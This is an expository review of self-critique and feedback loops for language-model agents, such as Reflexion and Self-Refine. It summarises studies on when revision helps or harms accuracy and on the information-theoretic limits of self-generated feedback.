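# Private self-critique and public feedback in generate-and-revise loops for language-model agents

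## Generate-and-revise loops and the kinds of feedback

In a generate-and-revise loop, a language model writes something, receives feedback on it and writes again. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by continuing the text it already has, called its context. A language-model agent is such a model inside a program that lets it take several steps, such as running code, saving notes or posting messages. These steps leave room for criticism and another attempt. Users also ask for revisions themselves. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found some form of revision request in about 10% of 159,134 queries to ChatGPT.

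The feedback in a generate-and-revise loop may come from the model itself and remain private, or it may come from other models, users or an audience, sometimes in a discussion they can all read. Developers of both kinds of loop report better writing. The cause of the improvement is harder to establish, because the two kinds differ in more than who gives the feedback and who can see it.

Three roles recur in these loops. The writer is the model that produces and revises the work. The critic is whoever or whatever supplies the feedback. The judge scores the result for the study and ideally has no part in the criticism.

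### One reply, two drafts

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a loop in which one model is both writer and critic. A user mentions an interest in playing table tennis, and the model replies that it must be a great way to socialize and stay active. When prompted to criticize this reply, the same model writes that it contains no information about table tennis and misses what the user needs. With that criticism in its context, the model writes a second reply, which calls table tennis a fun sport that takes quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before or wants to learn.

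In symbols, x is the task (here, answering the user's remark), yₜ is draft number t and fₜ is the feedback on that draft. A fourth term, mₜ, is memory: stored notes from earlier work that the program places in the writer's context. The writer W then produces the next draft from all four:

yₜ₊₁ ~ W(x, yₜ, fₜ, mₜ)

The sign "~" means "drawn from". The writer assigns probabilities to many possible texts and samples one, so the same inputs can give different drafts, and some second drafts will be better than the first by chance. Madaan and colleagues use nearly the same notation without a separate memory. Their writer's input includes every earlier draft and criticism, so a mistake from the first round is still in the input in the third. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in their experiments, or when the criticism contains a signal that no more work is needed.

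Any of the terms can be empty. In what Lee and colleagues call self-refinement, fₜ is empty, so the writer gets a request to improve its answer but no hint about what is wrong. In guided refinement, fₜ lists the requirements that the last draft failed. An intermediate version reveals only part of the checklist, such as five of ten items, and leaves the writer to find the other problems. The method called Self-Refine is not self-refinement in this sense, because its writer receives explicit criticism that it generated itself.

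### Four questions inside "private or public"

Private self-critique is feedback that an agent writes about its own work and that no other agent sees. Public feedback comes from others, and others can read it and respond. The distinction combines four separate questions: who writes the feedback, whether it carries information from outside the model, who can see it, and how long the system keeps it.

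Who writes the feedback matters because a separate critic may notice what the writer missed, though it may also miss the same things. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve agents through language, cites evidence that self-correction suffers when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. It adds that debate among models with the same biases tends to end in redundant consensus.

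Feedback is grounded when it carries information from outside the model, such as a test result or a real reader's reaction. The criticism of the table-tennis reply was ungrounded because everything in it followed from the user's remark and the draft. If the user had written back to mention a bad knee, the writer would have learned something that rereading could not reveal. Grounded feedback still has a weakness, which Tayal and colleagues describe as a problem of attribution. A model can receive an accurate error report and still blame the wrong line of code.

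Who can see feedback depends partly on how a system is built. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which agents serve several users, defines private memory as notes that only the agent that wrote them can read, and shared memory as a single store that every agent can read and write. A system can also show agents some of one another's work and hide the rest. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in a blind peer review process for science fiction, where three writers criticise one another's first drafts but don't see one another's revisions. This is meant to give the writers outside criticism without making their stories more alike.

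Tayal and colleagues classify their whole field by how long feedback lasts rather than by its source, because the same words have different effects depending on when an agent uses them. For example, an error message can guide one repair and then be discarded, or it can become training data and permanently change the model.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes a similar separation for shared memory. It treats who may read a note, where the note came from, which version is current and how it spreads between agents as distinct settings, each of which can fail without the others.

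In practice, answering one of the four questions does not answer the others. A unit test, a short program that checks whether another program gives the right output, is grounded but private because only the writer sees the result. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the writer composes private notes on its failures, but those notes can be based on an executed test, a check against the correct answer or the response of a simulated environment. *Multi-Agent Comedy Club* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a stand-up community where critics and audience members discuss performances in the open. This discussion is public but not grounded, since all 35 agents run on the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

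Moltbook, a persistent social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, complicates the question of how long feedback lasts, because a comment may remain on the site while the agent it was meant for retains nothing. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes how agents post, comment and vote there. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that an agent's memory file is optional and sits on a private machine.

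The table compares these systems and Memory-as-a-Tool on the four questions. Memory-as-a-Tool, a method from *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), saves lessons from criticism in files.

| System | Who writes the feedback | Information from outside the model | Who can see it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The writer | None | The writer | Until the piece is finished |
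| Reflexion | The writer, after a success or failure signal | Often: tests, answer checks, an environment | The writer | Later attempts at the same task, usually the last one to three notes |
| RefineBench, guided refinement | Another model applying a checklist | Yes: the checklist | The writer | Up to five turns on one problem |
| LLM Review | Two other writers running on the same model | None | The group, though revised drafts stay hidden | Three rounds on one story |
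| Memory-as-a-Tool | Another model applying a hidden scoring guide | Yes: the scoring guide | The writer | Across pieces, in files |
| Comedy community | Critics and audience running on the same model | None | Every agent | Across 50 rounds, in a searchable store |
| Moltbook | Other agents, on various models | Possible, since agents have different owners and outside jobs | All agents and human onlookers | On the site; in the writer's memory only if it saves it |

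Self-Refine and the comedy community differ in author, audience and duration. If the comedy community produced better jokes than Self-Refine, publicity would therefore be only one of three possible explanations.

### Revising one piece and carrying lessons to the next

The last column hides a difference in what the writer is doing. When it revises, it has a draft and specific comments on that draft. When it starts a new piece, it has neither, and anything it learned must arrive through memory. For a new task x′ the formula shrinks to

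y′₀ ~ W(x′, m)

where m holds what the system kept from earlier feedback. Reflexion falls in between, since the writer begins again from scratch but on the same task. In the comedy community each performer writes once per topic and never revises, so feedback can only affect later topics.

Revising the current draft and improving later ones call for different kinds of comment. Gallego gives the example of a critic complaining that paragraph two lacks synesthetic language, meaning descriptions that mix the senses. This comment is enough to fix the paragraph but doesn't help with the next essay. In Gallego's method, the writer therefore drafts a text, receives feedback from an evaluator model with a private scoring guide, and turns the feedback into a general rule, which it saves in a file. In this example, the rule is to favour colours that sound and sounds that taste. Before the next task,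 the writer lists its files, uses their names to decide which are relevant, and reads those.

Gallego compared this with a self-critique loop in which the writer checked every draft directly against the scoring guide. Over sequences of three related tasks, the writer with memory started at the level of a plain first draft and matched or passed self-critique after two rounds of feedback. It also generated less text, because criticising and rewriting every piece typically doubles or triples the amount the model must produce. In a longer run of 12 mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with memory and feedback against 0.52 with neither. This gap combines the value of memory with the value of knowing the evaluator's preferences, because the baseline writer never learned what the scoring guide rewarded and the evaluator that wrote the feedback also gave the marks.

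Memory can also preserve bad advice. A wrong rule saved in a file can affect every later piece for which the writer consults it, rather than spoiling a single revision as a wrong comment on a draft does.

### Why a joke is harder to score than a proof

Mathematical answers can usually be checked for correctness, and code can usually be tested. A short story has no comparable check, which affects the critic as much as the judge.

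Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's shared taste is hard to put into words. They used 317 million judgments, such as prizes, acceptances and votes, on 2.8 million texts to build three predictors of which texts people favoured. The first used only checks that a program can run, the second added criteria stated in words, and the third learned directly from the texts and judgments. The third predictor's advantage over the second indicates how much of the shared taste the stated criteria miss. Words captured at least 85% of that taste in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

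The divide is a matter of degree, since some mathematical tasks also left a gap of up to 26%. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they don't claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge. Still, the finding bears on loops whose feedback consists of sentences. If part of what makes a story good is hard to put into words, even a careful critique will probably leave it out, while a vote or a laugh might reflect it without explaining it. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment, as they do in public feedback.

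Readers of open-ended work also disagree. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) showed expert and lay judges 150 pairs of literary excerpts, each with one excerpt by a trained writer and one by a prompted model. By majority vote, the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs, while the lay judges preferred it in 44.0%. The gap between the groups nearly disappeared after the researchers trained a model on each author's books, so the gap depended on the texts as well as the readers.

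Finally, quality has several dimensions, and a revision can improve one while worsening another, as when a joke becomes both funnier and crueller. In the evaluation for *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three annotators largely agreed on which of two texts was more creative, but agreed less often than expected by chance on which was of higher quality. They had only 14 prompts in common, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, when a study asks readers to pick "the better text", each reader has to decide what "better" means.

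### How studies measure the result

In a forced choice, a reader sees two texts for the same task, normally without labels and in random order, and picks one. Researchers usually report a win rate, where 50% means no overall preference. They count wins by individual votes or by the majority verdict on each pair, and the two methods can give very different results. If three readers out of five prefer the revised text in every pair, its win rate is 60% by votes and 100% by majority verdicts. A forced choice also records narrow and overwhelming preferences in the same way.

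With rating scales, readers score each quality separately. The nine student raters in the study by Li, Song and colleagues scored stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including character depth and world-building. Ratings can show what improved and by how much. But one reader's 3 may be another's 4, so some studies take the difference between each reader's own two scores before averaging.

A model judge is a language model that chooses between texts or rates them in place of a human reader. It is fast and cheap, but its record on open-ended writing is mixed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on pairs of texts matched for correctness and length, so the texts differed mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. General-purpose models of that year agreed with human experts' preferences 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. One smaller model, trained to reason before scoring,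 reached 81.8% in English. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that model judges rank whole story-writing systems much as people do, but agree only moderately or weakly with people about individual stories. A loop's average score may therefore be more trustworthy than the judge's verdict on any one draft.

Agreement between raters indicates how far a result depends on who happened to read the texts. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which two raters coincide, but some of that is luck. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for it:

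κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In a reader study for *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five people compared drama scripts and could answer left, right or tie. Pairs of readers agreed 52% of the time, but κ was only 0.197 because they would have agreed about 40% of the time by chance. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, κ for writing quality was 0.41–0.67 among experts and 0.07–0.22 among lay readers.

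For ratings, studies often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares real differences between texts with the noise that raters add. It can describe a single rater or the average of a panel, and the panel figure is higher because averaging partly cancels individual quirks. For example, a reliability of 0.33 for one rater becomes about 0.71 for the average of five. A study can therefore report both a high panel ICC and a low κ. Readers with different tastes can also disagree on most pairs and still show a consistent average preference for the revised text over hundreds of pairs.

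## Reflexion and Self-Refine: how self-written feedback works

Reflexion and Self-Refine, both from 2023, are the standard early examples of private self-critique. Both work only through the text in the model's context. They do not train the model, so its weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay the same.

Reflexion and Self-Refine differ in what starts a revision. In Reflexion, the agent first gets a signal that it has failed and then writes about what went wrong. In Self-Refine, the model's own criticism is usually the only signal. Most of the results below come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since surpassed these, so the scores are now useful mainly as evidence of how the loops work.

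### Reflexion: trying again with notes on past failures

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three components. The actor is the writer, which attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt, and the self-reflection model turns that score into written criticism. One trial runs as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task. The program records its actions and the responses to them as a trajectory, τₜ.
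2. The evaluator gives the trajectory a score, rₜ, which is often just "success" or "failure".
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes. It writes a new note, sₜ, on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The program adds the note to memory and keeps only the most recent few.
5. The task starts again from the beginning, with the notes in the actor's context.

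If Ω is the largest number of notes the memory can hold, the update in step 4 is

mₜ₊₁ = the last Ω notes in (mₜ, sₜ)

Shinn and colleagues kept Ω small because models at the time could process only a limited amount of text. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of trials.

If an agent takes 30 actions and then receives only a score showing that it failed, it doesn't know which action was the mistake. In reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, this is known as the credit assignment problem. Reflexion therefore has a language model guess which action was the mistake and write down its guess.

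### A mug and a desk lamp

An episode from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks, shows what such a note contains. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It opens several drawers and finds nothing useful, then goes to desk 1, which holds both objects. It picks up the mug but misses the lamp and goes to desk 2 to look for one. Desk 2 has no lamp, but the agent tries twice to use one anyway. Nothing happens, and the trial fails.

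In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there next time. In the second trial, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The diagnosis in this note is doubtful. In the second trial the agent again planned to find the mug first and the lamp second, and this time the order did no harm. Knowing the lamp's location, which the agent had learned from the environment, seems to have helped instead. A reflection can therefore be useful even if its explanation of the failure is wrong, because it also carries information from one trial to the next.

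### Where the signal came from

The notes are private, but the signal that prompts them often comes from outside the model, and its source depends on the task.

| Task | What signalled a failure | Source of the signal | Result with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | No completion signal, plus repeated or too many actions | The environment and a hand-written rule | 130 of 134 tasks solved, 22 points above the baseline |
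| HotPotQA, factual questions | The answer did not match the known answer | An answer key | GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% with Wikipedia search |
| HumanEval, Python programs | The program failed a test | Tests the model wrote, which a computer ran | GPT-4 rose from 80.1% to 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python programs | The program failed a test | Tests the model wrote, which a computer ran | GPT-4 fell from 80.1% to 77.1% |
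| WebShop, online shopping | The purchase did not meet the request | The environment | No significant gain |

The ALFWorld environment signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong. Shinn and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that ended a trial if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. They also tried a language model as the evaluator, but the figure of 130 tasks comes from trials that used the rule.

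In Reflexion's ALFWorld experiment, the baseline agent could also retry tasks, but it wrote no reflections. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the agent that wrote reflections kept solving new tasks through the twelfth, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. But the baseline agent also kept no record of what it had seen in earlier trials, such as where a lamp was. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether reflections helped by giving good advice or just by preserving such facts.

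A test on HotPotQA comes closer to isolating the effect of the written reflection. The questions require combining facts from several documents, and the agents received the relevant text. One agent could see its most recent failed attempt, and another could also see its own reflection on that attempt. The agent with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher.

The signal in HotPotQA also gave the agent a good deal of information. After each trial, the program compared the agent's answer with the correct one and reported whether they matched. The agent never saw the correct answer, but learning that a guess is wrong can narrow the options considerably. One example in the appendix asks which of two musicians, Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, has been in more bands. The agent answers Doherty and learns that this is incorrect, which leaves Craig as the only other possible answer. On its second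 attempt, it credits each of them with seven bands but still concludes that Craig has been in more, and its answer is marked correct.

The agent also retried only the questions it had answered incorrectly. It never revisited a correct answer, so its score could not fall.

### Self-written tests and their mistakes

For programming tasks, the agent evaluated its program by running it against up to six unit tests it had written itself, then reflected on any failures. The benchmark's hidden tests ran only after the agent submitted its final program. Feedback from the agent's own tests is only half grounded, because the computer runs the program but the model decides what the output should be, and it may be wrong.

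Tayal and colleagues credit the 91% on HumanEval to "verbal self-reflection alone". Shinn and colleagues' own ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, suggests otherwise. They used 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust:

- GPT-4 with a single attempt solved 60%.
- With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%.
- With tests but no reflection, it solved 60%.
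- With both, it solved 68%.

Each 8-point step is only four problems, so chance could explain part of the pattern. Still, reflection without tests did worse than no loop. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept making harmful edits. Tests without reflection caught errors, but the agent's repairs did not use what the tests had revealed.

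On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the full Reflexion method lowered GPT-4's score in Python. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to faulty programs passing the tests that the agent wrote. Programs that passed all of the agent's tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Accepting a wrong first draft leaves the agent's score where it would have been without the loop. The score falls only if the agent also replaces correct programs with wrong ones, which can happen when a faulty test rejects a correct program. Such rejections were also common. Of the Python MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests, 59% were correct. In the Rust version of MBPP, the tests passed about as many faulty programs, yet Reflexion raised the score from 70.9% to 75.4%. A somewhat smaller share of the Rust programs that failed the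 tests, 51%, were correct.

The loop also depends on the model's ability to write useful criticism. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

### Why the notes failed in an online shop

WebShop is a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. The reflections the agent wrote were also unhelpful.

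Reflexion attributes the agent's failure on the shopping task to a need for diverse exploration. In ALFWorld, the agent can see which actions are available, so a note can point to one it missed. A shop's search engine accepts any words and may respond badly to most of them, so the agent has to try a very different query rather than correct an identifiable mistake. Creative writing could pose a similar problem. A dull story may contain no single mistake to fix, and a note about its weaknesses won't necessarily lead to a better idea.

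Later results on WebShop are more favorable to Reflexion. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Reflexion completed 28.8% of WebShop requests, compared with 19.5% for ReAct, the method of alternating reasoning and action on which Shinn and colleagues had built their agent. On ALFWorld, Reflexion scored 42.7% and ReAct 31.2%. Written notes can therefore help on WebShop, though most requests still failed.

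Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model to explore. Their agent reviews each attempt and earns a reward for partial progress, such as finding the right item but failing to buy it. It also saves written lessons and gives a bonus to those it has seldom used when choosing which to reread. It completed 82.3% of WebShop requests, compared with 66.9% for reinforcement learning without these additions. Training therefore accounts for most of the improvement over Reflexion, and the exploration rewards and lessons together account for the rest.

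### Self-Refine: one model as writer and critic

In Self-Refine, the same model drafts, criticises and revises, using a separate prompt with a few worked examples for each step. The examples of criticism are meant to be specific (pointing to particular phrases) and actionable (proposing a change). Madaan and colleagues wrote these examples themselves for several tasks, so the model's criticism follows a human idea of good work.

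In one task, the model invents an acronym for a title and then gives it up to five points each for pronunciation, spelling, relevance to the title, positive associations and familiarity. One run began with USTACCSF, which the model scored at 11 out of 25, mainly because it was almost impossible to say or spell. The next version, TACC-SIM, scored 17. The third, TACCSF, was again hard to pronounce and dropped to 12, and the fourth, TACC-SIMF, returned to 17. Because a revision can be worse than the draft before it, the program returns the version with the highest score rather than the last one. The model's criticism therefore both guides the next draft and determines which draft the user gets.

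Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. The table shows five of them, with the first draft's result before each arrow and Self-Refine's result after it.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | % of comparisons won | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Acronyms | % of comparisons won | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
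| Reversing a review's sentiment | % of comparisons won | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Text that must include 20–30 given concepts | % coverage | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| School mathematics | % solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

In the first three rows, a model judge compared the two versions, and comparisons not counted for either version were ties. Model judges have biases, but people also preferred the refined texts. Madaan and colleagues compared 150 pairs per task themselves, without knowing which version was which. They chose the refined text over the first draft by 75% to 21% for sentiment, 45% to 12% for acronyms and 48% to 20% for dialogue.

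The gains are large, but it is less clear what improved. When the task was to turn a positive review negative, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 92% of its first drafts and 93.6% of its refined ones, according to a standard sentiment classifier. The refined reviews were preferred mostly because they were more emphatic and colourful. According to Madaan and colleagues, the refined dialogue replies were more engaging, but they were also generally more elaborate, and some readers may just have preferred longer replies.

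In mathematics, the loop added almost nothing because the model rarely found its own mistakes. A wrong solution can look consistent from beginning to end, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

### How much did the content of the criticism matter?

Madaan and colleagues compared three versions of the revision loop to test whether the criticism itself improved the output. In the first, the model received specific feedback, such as advice to avoid repeated calculations in a code loop. In the second, it received generic feedback, such as advice to make the code more efficient. In the third, it revised without feedback.

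| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on every task, but its advantage over generic feedback was large only on the sentiment task. For acronyms the difference was 2.4 points, and the score of 56.4 was uncertain by about 8 points either way. Much of the benefit there may have come from asking for another version with some goal in mind, rather than from specific comments.

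Madaan and colleagues also read 70 examples from the code and mathematics tasks, 35 successes and 35 failures. Bad feedback caused most of the failures, with an unsuitable fix suggested in 61% of them and the error put in the wrong place in 33%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. But a third of the successes followed feedback that was partly wrong, so a better second draft doesn't prove that the feedback was sound.

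Self-Refine might also improve results just by giving the model more chances. To test this, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four independent drafts and compared the refined text with all of them. Human judges still preferred the refined version. This is evidence against that explanation, but the comparison was uneven because four drafts use fewer model calls than four rounds of criticism and revision.

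### Correct answers as a hidden signal

A few months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged this line of work in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. Their main finding was that several reported gains in reasoning had depended on access to the correct answers.

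In these experiments, the program checked each answer against an answer key, which researchers call an oracle, and stopped the loop once the answer was right. Huang and colleagues first reproduced the gains with the oracle, then removed it so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and the HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion study. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

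| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

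Every gain disappeared without the key, and after two rounds every score was below that of the first answer. A little arithmetic shows why the key matters so much. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, a the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is then

p + (1 − p)a − pb

The answer key prevents right answers from being changed, so the last term drops out and the result can't be lower than p. Without the key, a strong model has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. GPT-4 began with 95.5% on GSM8K, so to break even it would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

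In one of the word problems, GPT-3.5 miscalculated the cost of gift bags for a party, then corrected the error when the researchers told it to review its answer and find problems. In another, it correctly worked out the daily cost of eating two yogurts when four cost $5, but the same instruction led it to report a nonexistent mistake and spoil its answer. Asking a model to find problems suggests that there are some, but more neutral wording didn't solve this. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds with a prompt that said the answer might be correct or incorrect.

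The objection applies directly to Reflexion's results on HotPotQA, where the answer key was the evaluator. It has less force in ALFWorld, since an agent in a real environment may well be able to see whether it has finished. It does not apply to HumanEval, where the agent wrote its own tests. Huang and colleagues recommend using such outside feedback wherever it is available.

Self-Refine's mathematics results are harder to interpret. In an appendix, Madaan and colleagues write that they used the correct label to decide when to move from one point in the loop to the next. It isn't clear how much this affected their main figures, because they also report a separate experiment with correctness information. In that experiment, the model revised only its wrong answers, and GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%.

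A second objection applies more directly to writing. In Self-Refine's constrained text task, the original prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include every concept on the list. The feedback prompt did, through a question about which concepts were missing, so the second draft had better instructions as well as criticism. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all of the concepts. Coverage on the first attempt rose to 81.8%, above the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Running the Self-Refine loop on these drafts then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

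In one comparison, a simple majority vote over a model's answers did better than a debate among three copies of the model, with the same number of answers in each.

Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that self-correction may help with style or safety, because a model can often detect an inappropriate reply even when it can't find an error in its own reasoning. Their results therefore don't overturn Self-Refine's gains in dialogue, but they show that such gains need to be checked against the results of a first prompt that already contains all the information given to the critic.

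### Self-correction in reasoning models

Since 2023, developers have built much of this loop into the models. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before giving its final answer, often checking or reconsidering its work along the way. Developers typically train such models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the correct answers are used during training instead of in the loop.

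These models are far better at mathematics than their predecessors, but the checking they do after reaching an answer seems to contribute little. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. It defined reflection as everything a model wrote after first reaching a possible answer. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text the models generated and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

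This method doesn't count mistakes that a model catches before its first answer, so it probably understates the value of self-checking as a whole. Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on worked solutions with either little or a lot of reflection. Training on the solutions with more reflection led to accuracy about 4 points higher. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from correcting answers afterwards.

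*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports something similar for two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. When they checked their answers, they mostly repeated their earlier reasoning and added little new information about possible errors.

Part of the explanation may be that better models make errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models on 500 difficult word problems each. GPT-3.5 solved 66% of them and corrected 26.8% of its errors without help, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected 16.7%. The paper hypothesizes that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. The evidence is thin, because the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and corrected about five. Surprisingly, all three models became worse at correcting their errors when they were told where the errors were.

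The strongest evidence that self-correction has improved comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five more recent models without an answer key or any other outside feedback. The largest gains came on SAT problems, in which a model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Solutions can be very hard to find but are easy to check. On these problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases.

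The models did more harm on problems that are harder to check. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong, a slight net loss. Across the roughly 23 problem types in that benchmark family, gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify, although Stav and colleagues used language models to rate how verifiable each type was. They also didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, such as voting among several answers.

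The study includes no long-form writing, but one of its games, Codenames, is similar in that there are usually many reasonable answers and no single correct one. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Four of the five models scored higher after reconsidering their clues, two of them by a statistically significant margin. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not that clue was good.

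## What a critic can add in theory

Reflexion's notes helped in the household tasks because they carried facts from the environment, such as the location of a lamp. Self-Refine improved dialogue replies without any outside signal. Simple mathematics explains how both can happen, why repeated revision can make good work worse, and why thirty critics may help little more than one.

### Facts the model does not have

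Suppose a model writes a column for a local newsletter whose readers either all enjoy puns or all hate them. Both are equally likely, and nothing in the model's training or prompt indicates which is true. The model drafts a column full of puns and then criticises it. Its critique may be that the puns are laboured or that a newsletter should be playful, but neither point is based on evidence about these readers. If the model follows its critique, the column will suit them half the time, the same as if it had tossed a coin.

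Now suppose a reader replies, and that such replies match the general taste 80% of the time. A writer that follows the reply will then be right 80% of the time. In information theory, one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The reply supplies about 0.28 bits, while the self-critique supplies none.

The general rule is the data processing inequality. Let Y be the readers' taste, C everything the model has to work with, and F the critique it produces from C. Then

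I(Y; F) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Random sampling doesn't help, because the model's random choices have nothing to do with the readers. C does include everything the model absorbed in training, which covers a great deal about readers in general. A self-critique can draw on all of that. But as Tayal and colleagues point out, when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, internal feedback can't identify what is missing.

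The same limit applies to groups of agents. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, consider agents that pass messages based on a shared context. The messages can't contain more information about the right answer than the context does, so an ideal single agent with the full context would do at least as well. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) gives a similar proof for repeated discussion. If each round depends only on the previous one, information about the original evidence can't increase, and a vote or summary may discard some of it. The information can increase if the agents access the evidence again.

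*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that extra context helps only to the extent that it carries information beyond the input. Comments from other copies of the writer's model therefore bring no new facts about readers if those copies have seen only the draft, even if the comments are posted publicly. A person's comment can be uninformative too. A subscriber who writes that the column contains many puns tells the writer nothing new, but the writer does learn something about readers if a subscriber cancels because of the puns.

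### Information that is present but hard to use

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. It determines what they are, so finding them adds no information, but most people can't see them at a glance. Once someone suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that more computation can make existing information easier to use but can't increase the amount of it.

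This is why self-critique can work without outside facts, and why the inequality doesn't settle whether one agent or several will do better in practice. *PACE* (2026) states that Tran and Kiela's argument requires both systems to have the same budget of reasoning text and the single agent not to get worse as its context grows. Several agents can do better when a single agent loses track of a long context, or when they run separate tools.

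A critic can fail to use information it has in context. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Refinement improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. The models had the original text, but they seem to have rewritten the translation in their preferred style instead of finding the draft's errors.

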